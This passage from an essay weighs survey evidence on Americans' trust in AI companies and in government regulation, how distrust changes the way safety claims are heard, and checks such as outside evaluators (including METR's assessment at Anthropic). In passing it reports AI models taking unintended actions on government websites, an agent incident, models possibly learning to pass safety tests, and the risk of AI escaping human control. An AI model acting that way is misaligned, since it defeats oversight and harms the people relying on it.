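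The preference for government is not shared everywhere. When technology firms wrote a proposal, support for it fell by 10.5 points in China, 5.7 in Germany, 5.2 in the United Kingdom and 2.8 in the United States, but rose by 2.6 points in Brazil. People in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less able to govern complicated technology, so the choice would depend on trust in government as well as trust in companies.

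### Distrust of government

Someone who distrusts AI companies may also distrust the government that would regulate them. Zhang and Dafoe describe two studies that lead to different expectations about whether such a person would support regulation. In one, Aghion and colleagues (2010) found that people who distrust others in general are more likely to support government regulation, even when they consider the government corrupt. People who expect businesses to cheat might reasonably think that regulation by a corrupt government is better than no regulation.

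Pitlik and Kouba (2015), who used more extensive survey data, found that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. On this account, distrust of companies is not enough by itself, because someone who distrusts the government just as much has no particular reason to give it more power. Someone with moderate trust in companies may still want regulation if they trust the government even more.

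Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that support for slowing AI depends on the gap between people's trust in government and their trust in companies. If so, an extra point of trust in government should raise support by as much as an extra point of trust in companies lowers it. The effects do match when converted from standard deviations to points on the original scales. Before the analysis includes perceived risk, each extra point of trust in government is associated with 0.23 points more support for slowing AI, and each extra point of trust in companies with 0.23 points less. For bans, however, trust in government has about twice the effect of trust in companies.

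The match depends on how the researchers measured trust in government. Two of their three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is more about ability than trustworthiness. When the researchers used only the question that mentions trust, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from +0.23 to +0.09, while the coefficient for companies was −0.21. Belief that regulation would work may therefore matter more than trust in the government's intentions.

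That single question also shows why simple comparisons can mislead. People who trust the government more tend to support slowing AI less (a correlation of −0.28). They also tend to trust AI companies more (a correlation of 0.68), which gives them less reason to want a slowdown. Trust in government is associated with more support for a slowdown only when comparing people with similar levels of trust in companies and in AI.

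In the seven-country survey, trust in government made no significant difference to whether people thought AI required regulation. But people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred rules made by government authorities.

### Who Americans want in charge

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among 30 countries. The average was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share at 81%. Americans were more evenly divided in a Pew Research Center survey the same year, which asked about regulating AI effectively, with 44% trusting their government and 47% distrusting it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack confidence in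 the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023.

Americans trust the two main political parties about equally to handle AI. In a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

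Americans tend to prefer that the government, rather than AI companies, have the final say on AI safety. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight. When the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% wanted the government to decide and 16% wanted the companies to. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports stronger AI rules, found a similar preference for government-led safety standards.

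Some polls also offer independent experts as an answer. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in October to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Gallup asked who should write the rules and who should test AI systems before release, and allowed more than one answer.

| Question | Government | AI companies | Independent experts | Poll |
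|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should have the final say on safety | 49% | 16% | | Verasight |
| Who should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% | | AI Policy Institute |
| Who should write the rules | 54% | 53% (jointly) | | Vigers and Lall |
| Who should test systems before release | 48% | 37% (each company) | 72% | Vigers and Lall |
| Whom people most trust to regulate AI | 33% (new federal agency) | 21% | 48% | Navigator Research |

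The Gallup result on writing rules seems consistent with the others, even though it puts companies level with the government. The 53% who favored companies wanted them to agree on a shared set of rules, and only 16% would let each company write its own. Many people seem willing to include the industry as long as no company decides for itself what is safe.

Many people suspect AI companies' motives even when the companies propose regulations for their own industry. When Verasight asked about these proposals, 43% of respondents said they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% said both aims counted equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say.

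Independent experts rank first in each of these polls that includes them as an option. *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found a similar preference. Asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, Americans ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above technology companies, which came fourth. People who distrust both companies and politicians find experts appealing because experts don't sell AI products or run for office.

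Independent experts are an easy choice for poll respondents because the questions leave open who would choose the experts, pay them or act on their findings. An expert panel can conclude that a model is dangerous, but it needs legal authority to keep the model off the market. In Verasight's survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Americans may prefer that experts judge the risks and the government enforce the decisions, but no single question in these polls covers that combination. In Navigator's poll, 17% trusted none of the listed bodies to regulate AI.

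Both of the older studies could explain why Americans would give so much power to a government they distrust. Americans may want regulation even from a government they think badly of, as Aghion and colleagues would predict. Pitlik and Kouba would predict the same result because Americans distrust technology companies slightly more than the government. In the USC survey, 71% had no trust at all in big technology companies on data centres, compared with 59% for the national government. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to look separately at people who distrust both companies and the government but trust companies more. If those people also want government regulation, relative trust can't be the whole explanation.

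### Support for specific rules

Large majorities of Americans support specific safety rules when pollsters describe them. In the Verasight survey, 89% wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent experts to review those systems before release. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 91% thought it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who called it very important. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

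Such high support means that many people who trust the companies must want rules as well. Even if all of the 74% with little or no trust in AI leaders supported independent standards, nearly half of the other 26% must have supported them too. Distrust may increase demand for rules, but most of the public would probably want these rules even without it.

Some of the support is probably shallow. The answers to Verasight's question about disclosing test results add up to 100% without any "don't know" option, so people with no opinion had to choose a side. When the same survey let people say they weren't sure, about a third did. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states that Stanford HAI describes, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, but more than a third weren't sure.

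Support for oversight also depends on the alternative offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters chose between developing AI carefully and moving quickly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* compares support for strict regulation with support for minimal regulation to promote innovation.

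| Position on AI rules | Support | Alternative | Support for alternative | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review before release | 89% | Oppose it | 11% | Verasight |
| Independent standards, even if development slows | 86% | Oppose them | 9% | Quinnipiac University |
| Careful development | About 80% | Faster development to stay ahead of rivals | About 20% | Balara |
| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
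| Mandatory safety standards | 66% | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Required review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% | AI Policy Institute |
| Strict regulation | 59% | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 25% | Rutgers University |

A majority supports rules in every comparison, but that majority is smaller when the alternative is obviously appealing. The questions differ in too many other ways to show exactly how much each alternative matters. Strict regulation is also a stronger measure than independent review, so some people may reject it but support a more modest rule.

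Support for stopping AI development depends even more on whether a poll names alternatives. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But when the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful systems, only 21% chose the ban. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. These results suggest that many people who accept a pause would settle for something milder, although a pause until proof of safety is not the same as a ban.

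Polls that don't mention the drawbacks of regulation can still show how much resistance a rule would meet, and from whom. Support for AI regulation is broad even among groups with reasons to oppose it. Navigator found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025. Support was 61% among Republicans, 62% among frequent AI users and 57% among people who love the technology. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little.

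These polls can't show how much people would give up for safety. Quinnipiac and Gallup mentioned slower development as a drawback, but many people hardly see it as one. Labow reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, so a rule that slows it down would give them something they want in addition to safety. A harder test would be to mention higher prices, the loss of a free chatbot or a delay to a new medical treatment. Competition from a country such as China comes closer to a real sacrifice, and about 80% of voters still chose caution in the Fox News poll.

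*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. People can call action urgent without ranking it against anything else, so this doesn't show that they would change their vote over it.

Majority support for regulation can reverse when a survey question weighs it against a benefit people value. Stanford HAI describes an international survey by Ipsos and Google that asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. Worldwide, 58% chose the advances and 41% chose protection. Lundgren and Tallberg asked instead about protecting people from harm and found that respondents favored safety over innovation. People may therefore accept slower progress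 for the sake of safety, but not when regulation mainly protects existing businesses.

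## How distrust changes the way safety claims are heard

Distrust affects how people interpret what AI companies say, as well as what rules they want for those companies. A safety claim is a developer's public statement about danger or safety, such as an announcement that a new model passed its safety tests or a warning that criminals could use it to attack a hospital. Listeners who can't check a claim can still ask how much the developer knows, and whether it would have said the same thing if the claim were false.

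In *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, Renn and Levine divide trust in a message into five parts: competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency and good will. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. An AI developer can hardly be objective about a product it sells, but people may still trust a speaker with a vested interest who knows the subject and treats opposing arguments fairly. Speakers are also more persuasive when they say openly what they want the audience to believe, because people who have to guess suspect a hidden agenda, though persistent inconsistency does more lasting damage to trust than that suspicion does.

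The review also finds that when someone publicly challenges an expert's competence, listeners turn to other clues, such as the expert's suspected interests. Experts disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, so people are likely to pay close attention to developers' motives. Organisations that claim to serve a public good start with more trust but disappoint people more if they perform badly, which is a risk for any company that presents safety as its mission. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments with students. Many of these experiments date from the 1950s and 1960s, when experts persuaded people more reliably, according to Renn and Levine.

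### Accuracy and shared values

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) varied advisers' accuracy and values separately in an experiment reported in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from 32 activities, including hang-gliding, mining and taking heroin. For each activity, the students saw one estimate from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors were typically about 5% of the true figure and the other's about 20%. For the first 16 activities, the students saw the correct answer after each attempt, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. They got no feedback on the other 16.

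To vary trust in the advisers' motives, the researchers asked the students whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". One adviser then gave the same five answers as the student, and the other gave the opposite answers. The like-minded adviser was the accurate one for half the students and the inaccurate one for the other half.

Twyman and colleagues measured trust by how close each student's estimate came to each adviser's. If the worse adviser said 100 deaths per million, the better one said 200 and the student settled on 160, the student scored 0.6. A score of 0.5 meant equal trust in both. The average was 0.61 when the government agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. The students had learned who was more accurate, but they made little use of that knowledge. Given the size of the advisers' errors, the students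 would have done best by giving the better adviser about 94% of the weight.

Students also relied more on the adviser who shared their values, even though a person's views on money have no bearing on how well they estimate deaths from hang-gliding. Accuracy and shared values had separate effects. The researchers found no sign that students excused a like-minded adviser's mistakes, though the theory behind the experiment allowed for it. A developer whose values people dislike could therefore still gain influence by being right.

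That conclusion depends on people finding out who was right. The students saw 16 correct answers, whereas nobody can look up the true danger of a new AI model. People may then judge by motives instead. Siegrist and colleagues suggested this explanation after finding that past performance had little to do with confidence in those who manage electromagnetic fields, a risk their respondents did not know well. A follow-up study only partly supported it.

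The experiment also left out the suspicion that matters most for AI companies, which is that they are hiding bad test results. Both advisers made random errors, and neither had anything to gain from a high or low estimate. Disagreeing with an adviser about politics is different from suspecting deception. Someone who suspects deception might not be reassured by a company's expertise, since skilled staff could also be better at making a dangerous product look safe.

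The students favoured the better adviser less clearly when they rated their trust directly (0.57 and 0.55) than when they made their estimates. Twyman and colleagues conclude that questionnaires can be misleading about whom people rely on. The gap is small, and part of it may be measurement error. Still, it's a reason not to assume that people who tell a pollster they distrust AI companies ignore everything those companies say.

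### How far a claim should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule calculates how strongly someone should believe a claim after hearing it. The calculation uses how strongly they believed it before and an estimate of how often the speaker would make the claim if it were true and if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The listener trusts the developer and expects it to call safe systems safe 95% of the time and unsafe ones safe 10% of the time. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, this developer would call 105 safe, and 95 of those would actually be safe. A claim of safety from this developer should raise the listener's belief that the system is safe from 50% to about 90%.

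A second listener expects the developer to call unsafe systems safe 80% of the time. The developer would then call 175 systems safe, including 80 of the 100 unsafe ones. Only 95 of the 175 would actually be safe, so the same reassurance raises this listener's belief in safety to only about 54%. The listener may doubt the company's motives or its competence.

Distrust weakens warnings in the same way. Suppose a listener thinks a system is 50% likely to be dangerous and trusts its developer to warn about 90% of dangerous systems and only 10% of harmless ones. A warning then raises the listener's estimate to 90%. But a listener may suspect that the company uses warnings as marketing, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. If the listener expects the company to warn about 70% of harmless systems, still with 90% of dangerous ones, the warning raises the estimate only to about 56%.

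| What the developer says | How often it says so when true | How often it says so when false | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", from a trusted developer | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| "Safe", from a distrusted developer | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| "Dangerous", from a trusted developer | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| "Dangerous", from a developer suspected of marketing | 90% | 70% | 56% |
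| "Not safe", from a developer that nearly always says "safe" | 20% | 5% | 80% |

The last row uses the same distrusted developer as the second. It calls 80% of unsafe systems safe and admits that the other 20% are unsafe. It also calls 5% of safe systems unsafe. Its reassurance shifts the listener's estimate by 4 points, and its admission shifts it by 30. A listener therefore needs to know which claim serves the company's interest, and with AI that isn't obvious. Reassurance helps sell a model to cautious customers, but talk of danger may impress investors.

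A safety claim can also change what people think of the company. Suppose a listener thinks the developer is equally likely to be the trusted kind or the distrusted kind. Hearing "safe" raises this person's belief in safety to 68%, but it lowers their belief that the developer is the trusted kind to 38%, because the distrusted kind says "safe" far more often. If the listener began 80% sure that the system was unsafe, their belief that the developer is the trusted kind falls to about 25%. So the people most worried about AI have reason to think worst of a company that reassures them. Frewer and colleagues found something similar with modified food, where people inferred a source's motives from what they already thought of the product.

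These percentages are invented, and Twyman's students were far from ideal at weighing accuracy. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary distrust should only make a claim less informative, not reverse it. A reassurance should make someone more afraid only if they think the company says "safe" more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. That is possible if, for example, the company talks about safety only after an accident.

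### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 Americans had to weigh a developer's reassurance against a government's warning. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the public in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. On 9 June it released a version with extra safeguards, called Fable 5. A person close to the company said the government had helped test this version and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

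Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Digital Health Insights). Anthropic objected that the bypass had exposed only "minor" security flaws, which other public models could also find (Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of recklessness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

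The public had little evidence for judging between Anthropic and the government. The government did not publish its order, and Just Security argues that such private directives leave Americans uninformed about the threat. Both sides also had possible ulterior motives. Anthropic had a product to sell, while the government had already blacklisted the company on national security grounds after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

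Six days after the order, Verasight asked Americans who they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, the government or Anthropic. In the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic. Democrats also chose the government more often than Anthropic (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). Since the president was a Republican, party loyalty can't explain the whole result.

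The answers fit the idea that people discount a seller's reassurance, but they don't prove it. Some respondents may think that judging safety is the government's job, regardless of who is right. Others may prefer acting on a false warning to acting on a false reassurance, since a blocked chatbot is a smaller loss than a successful cyberattack. Most respondents had no opinion, and only 51% had heard of Claude.

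In the same survey, 43% thought that AI companies' proposed regulations mainly benefit the companies, or nearly two-thirds of those who had a view. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, at 53%. The wording may have raised these figures, because the answer about company benefit included the argument that such rules could "favor established players and block competition", which some respondents may never have considered.

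Most people who suspected the companies' motives still supported a rule like one a company had proposed. About a week before the survey, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In the survey, 89% supported independent review before release. Even if everyone who opposed it was among the 43% who thought companies' proposals were self-serving, about 70% of that group must have supported it. Distrust hasn't led most people to dismiss the dangers either, as some 85% were at least somewhat concerned that AI systems could act in ways humans can no longer control. However, none of these questions attributed the rule or the warning to a company, so the results don't show how much a developer's name would put people off.

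In a small experiment, Verasight tested whether naming the politician behind a bill changed support for it. The bill would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was 69% when the survey attributed the bill to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Senator Bernie Sanders, a difference that could just barely be due to chance. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. The experiment didn't test how people respond to safety claims from AI developers, but researchers could do that by randomly attributing the same claim to an AI company, a university or a government agency.

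### How critics received Amodei's warnings

Amodei's calls to slow AI development in 2026 drew two accusations that are easy to confuse. The first, that talk of danger is advertising, casts doubt on the danger itself. The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulations to its advantage. This accusation casts doubt on the proposed remedy, and it can be right even if the danger is real.

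When Amodei published an essay on AI's risks in January, Quartz mildly suggested that it was partly advertising, writing that it also "reads as a positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the familiar suspicion that he stokes fear to protect his market position. To her, he seems to feel a genuine duty to describe what he expects. Both Quartz and Ojha inferred his motives mostly from his prose and his job, which are weak evidence either way.

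In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He expected some people to respond with hostility, noting that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

Sacks soon responded by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and argued that product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, should discipline AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News the next day (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped draw attention to the issue, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026,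 *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

In June Sacks called Anthropic reckless for releasing a model, and in September he dismissed its warnings. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be careless with its own product and still exaggerate the dangers of AI in general. Someone who reasons this way will discount both the company's reassurances and its warnings.

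At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb its fixed costs and small ones can't. In a hypothetical case, a $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25% for a startup that earns $20 million.

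Sacks is right about how fixed costs work, but the harm to startups depends on which companies the law covers. A law that applied only to the most advanced systems would spare most startups, though it could still discourage a newcomer from trying to catch up with the leaders. It would also exempt small models, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too, especially the ones that people can download and alter.

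Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's warning while still distrusting Amodei himself. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. His distrust doesn't weaken the warning much, but it leads him to favor taking power away from Anthropic instead of trusting it.

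Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers also complained that AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. The executives aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since a technology can bring both. But they may sound inconsistent, which Renn and Levine's review suggests is damaging. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said the public can't trust billionaires to make decisions about its safety.

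### When a statement against interest counts for more

VandeHei and Allen answer the sceptics by pointing out that businesses normally fight limits on competition, whereas AI companies are now asking for them. "Maybe we should believe them," they write. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) replies that perhaps the companies just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Both arguments rest on the principle that a statement against interest deserves extra weight, because people rarely say things that hurt them unless they believe them. The two sides disagree about whether these statements are against the companies' interest.

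A company gives up less by calling for every company to slow down than by slowing down alone, because a law that delays all the leading companies equally can let whoever is ahead stay ahead. Amodei himself presents this as an advantage of coordination, which he says would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes coordination more practical, but it also makes a company's call for it weaker evidence of sincerity.

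A developer is more convincing when it slows down on its own. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, and it promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees' before any law required this. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives Anthropic partial credit, though he considers its safety standards far too low. He says the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate what it does.

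The details of a proposed law also help show whom it would benefit. A company that wanted to capture regulation would probably ask for a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complied. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and says complying with the law should not shield companies from liability. These terms count against the capture charge. However, Curi reports that an AI safety bill from Anthropic had included an override of state laws, and that a senior company official later walked back parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes such overrides unless rigorous federal rules are in place.

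An AI developer risks less by warning about AI in general than by admitting a problem with its own product. Amodei's main example of danger in September was an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Citing it could hardly hurt Anthropic, though he added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at his own company. Later that month he attended a gathering with President Trump and did not mention that Anthropic's models had taken unintended actions on government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published its account the next day. One official complained to Curi, "They were hiding the ball", while Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Disclosing the actions earlier would have been stronger evidence of candour than another essay about the risks of AI.

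Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation at about the time of Amodei's November essay. This agreement between rivals makes the calls somewhat more credible, because competitors should oppose a rule that would help only the leading company. But all of these companies are large, so they could gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

Employees' private doubts are harder to explain as a sales pitch. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Their employers make money from releasing models, so these employees have a financial reason to believe the models are safe to release. Their doubts still won't persuade someone who, like Sacks, suspects that a resignation can be staged. Such a listener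 would need evidence the company doesn't control, such as outside test results.

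## What can restore credibility, and whether it should

In Slovic's study of an imagined nuclear plant, trust rose most when people learned that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal authority to close the plant. The managers may be no more honest, skilled or careful than before, but the board can stop them, so residents depend less on the managers' good character.

### How shared control differs from reassurance

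People who live near a plant bear a risk that the operator controls. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a 2026 paper, traces the need for trust to this separation of exposure and control. A reassuring statement doesn't reduce the separation, but a board that can close the plant does, because it gives some control to the people who would be harmed.

Cvetkovich and Winter (2007), in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*, distinguish two grounds for relying on a stranger. One is trust, which they define as a judgement of the stranger's motives and character. They call the other relational assurances, such as enforced laws, fair procedures, accountability and a chance to be heard. For example, eBay got strangers to trade by publishing buyers' ratings of sellers, expelling traders who deceived people, and offering escrow accounts that pay the seller only once the buyer is satisfied.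 With these assurances, even people who suspect that most online sellers are dishonest can buy from them.

Air passengers similarly rely on safety rules and crew training without thinking about who the crew are. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many passengers no longer felt protected by these measures and began to scrutinise one another. On one flight, passengers refused to let the plane leave until someone they distrusted got off. Cvetkovich and Winter offer these cases only as illustrations, but the cases suggest that people go back to judging individuals when the assurances fail.

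Accepting outside control can also improve a manager's reputation, but only if the manager had a choice, because one with something to hide would be less likely to volunteer. In *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) found that people thought better of an organisation that volunteered for monitoring and penalties after a failure, but not of one that had them imposed on it. A law that forces every AI developer to accept inspection could therefore protect the public without making any developer look more honest.

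The distrusted developer in the earlier Bayesian example calls 95% of safe systems safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones, so its reassurance raises a listener's belief in safety from 50% to only 54%. Suppose an outside board must also approve each system, and it approves 95% of the safe systems and 25% of the unsafe ones it receives from the developer. Of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, about 90 safe and 20 unsafe ones would reach the public. The listener could then be 82% confident that a released system is safe without trusting the developer any more than before. If the developer chose what the board saw, and the board therefore approved 75% of the unsafe systems, confidence would reach only 60%. These figures are invented, but they show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can see.

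### Apologies after a failure

Companies more often respond to a failure with words. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed people a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. The accusation was that the accountant either didn't know the tax rules well enough or had broken them on purpose. The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but less when it concerned integrity.

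The likely reason is that capable people make mistakes too, so apologising for one can sound like a promise to learn, while admitting to deliberate dishonesty confirms what the listener feared about the person's character. But denial is risky. In a second experiment, it worked better than apologising when later evidence pointed to innocence, but worse when the evidence pointed to guilt.

*Understanding the effects of substantive responses on trust following a transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) tested two kinds of action: penance, in which the offender bears a cost, and regulation, in which the offender accepts controls that make a repeat harder. Both repaired trust to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance, which people found more informative after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity. So a company caught lying can't count on regaining trust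 by accepting an inspector, although the inspector may still prevent further lies.

These experiments mostly concern one person and one offence, whereas AI developers have had several incidents in a year, but the distinction still helps to sort those incidents. Connecting a test environment to the internet by mistake is a failure of competence, so an apology with a technical explanation suits it. Explaining why Anthropic was slow to report the false police tip would probably reassure people who blame poor monitoring, but do little for those who suspect concealment.

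The result about denials also suggests that regained trust doesn't prove improvement. In the first experiment, a denial restored trust even though participants had no evidence that it was true, so a guilty company could regain trust the same way.

### Who controls each check

AI developers and governments have proposed or begun several checks that go beyond assurances. The checks differ in who holds the information and who can act on it.

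| Check | Who decides what outsiders see | Who can stop a release | What it can leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | The developer | The developer | Tests it didn't run or chose not to publish |
| Outside testing before release | The developer supplies the model and the tester chooses the tests | The developer, unless a law gives someone else the power | Training, use inside the company and later changes |
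| Evaluators inside the company | The developer, through access and redactions | The developer | Whatever it withholds from the evaluators |
| Binding rules with penalties | Lawmakers and a regulator | The regulator, if the law allows it | Dangers that the rules omit or nobody can yet measure |

Companies publish little of what the public most wants to know. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* describes a March 2026 survey by the organisation, which studies what Americans expect of companies. The 2,012 US adults who took part ranked AI issues by priority, and the top three concerned safety. They also ranked using AI for advances in health, education and engineering above worries about jobs and the environment, so they weren't simply hostile to the technology.

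Just Capital then checked what 110 companies disclosed, most of them chosen for their good overall record. Its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* extended the check in August to 1,002 of the largest US-based companies.

| What the public ranked highest | Disclosed by the 110 companies | Disclosed by the 1,002 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm, deception and manipulation | 15% | 10% |
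| Keeping humans in charge | 25% | 14% |
| Protecting personal data and privacy | 34% | 23% |

Of the 1,002 companies, 498 disclosed nothing on any of nine AI issues. The most common disclosure, at 26%, was that the board of directors oversees AI, and 119 companies disclosed only that. A board of directors answers to shareholders, so it is nearly the opposite of the local board that impressed Slovic's students. But most of these companies use AI and don't develop advanced models, and a firm may protect data well without publishing an AI policy. Just Capital also sells a product that compares companies' reporting with public expectations, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

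Even a company that filled every cell of such a table would only have published policies. Outside testing goes further because someone else chooses the questions. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 3 December, told MPs that Britain's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (reproduced in UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He mentioned the institute's strong relationships with developers but did not mention any power to block a release.

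Even a tester with that power would lack an agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established standards, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Models may also have learned in training to do well on the tests. Cotra wants the evidence made public because outsiders can't develop standards from judgements if they can't see what those judgements are based on. Binding rules would let a regulator demand documents and punish false statements, which the voluntary checks don't allow, but the regulator still couldn't enforce a safety limit that nobody knows how to measure.

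### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best test so far of evaluators inside a company is at Anthropic, which admitted staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In September 2026 Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

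According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

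Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's findings. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow AI R&D. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

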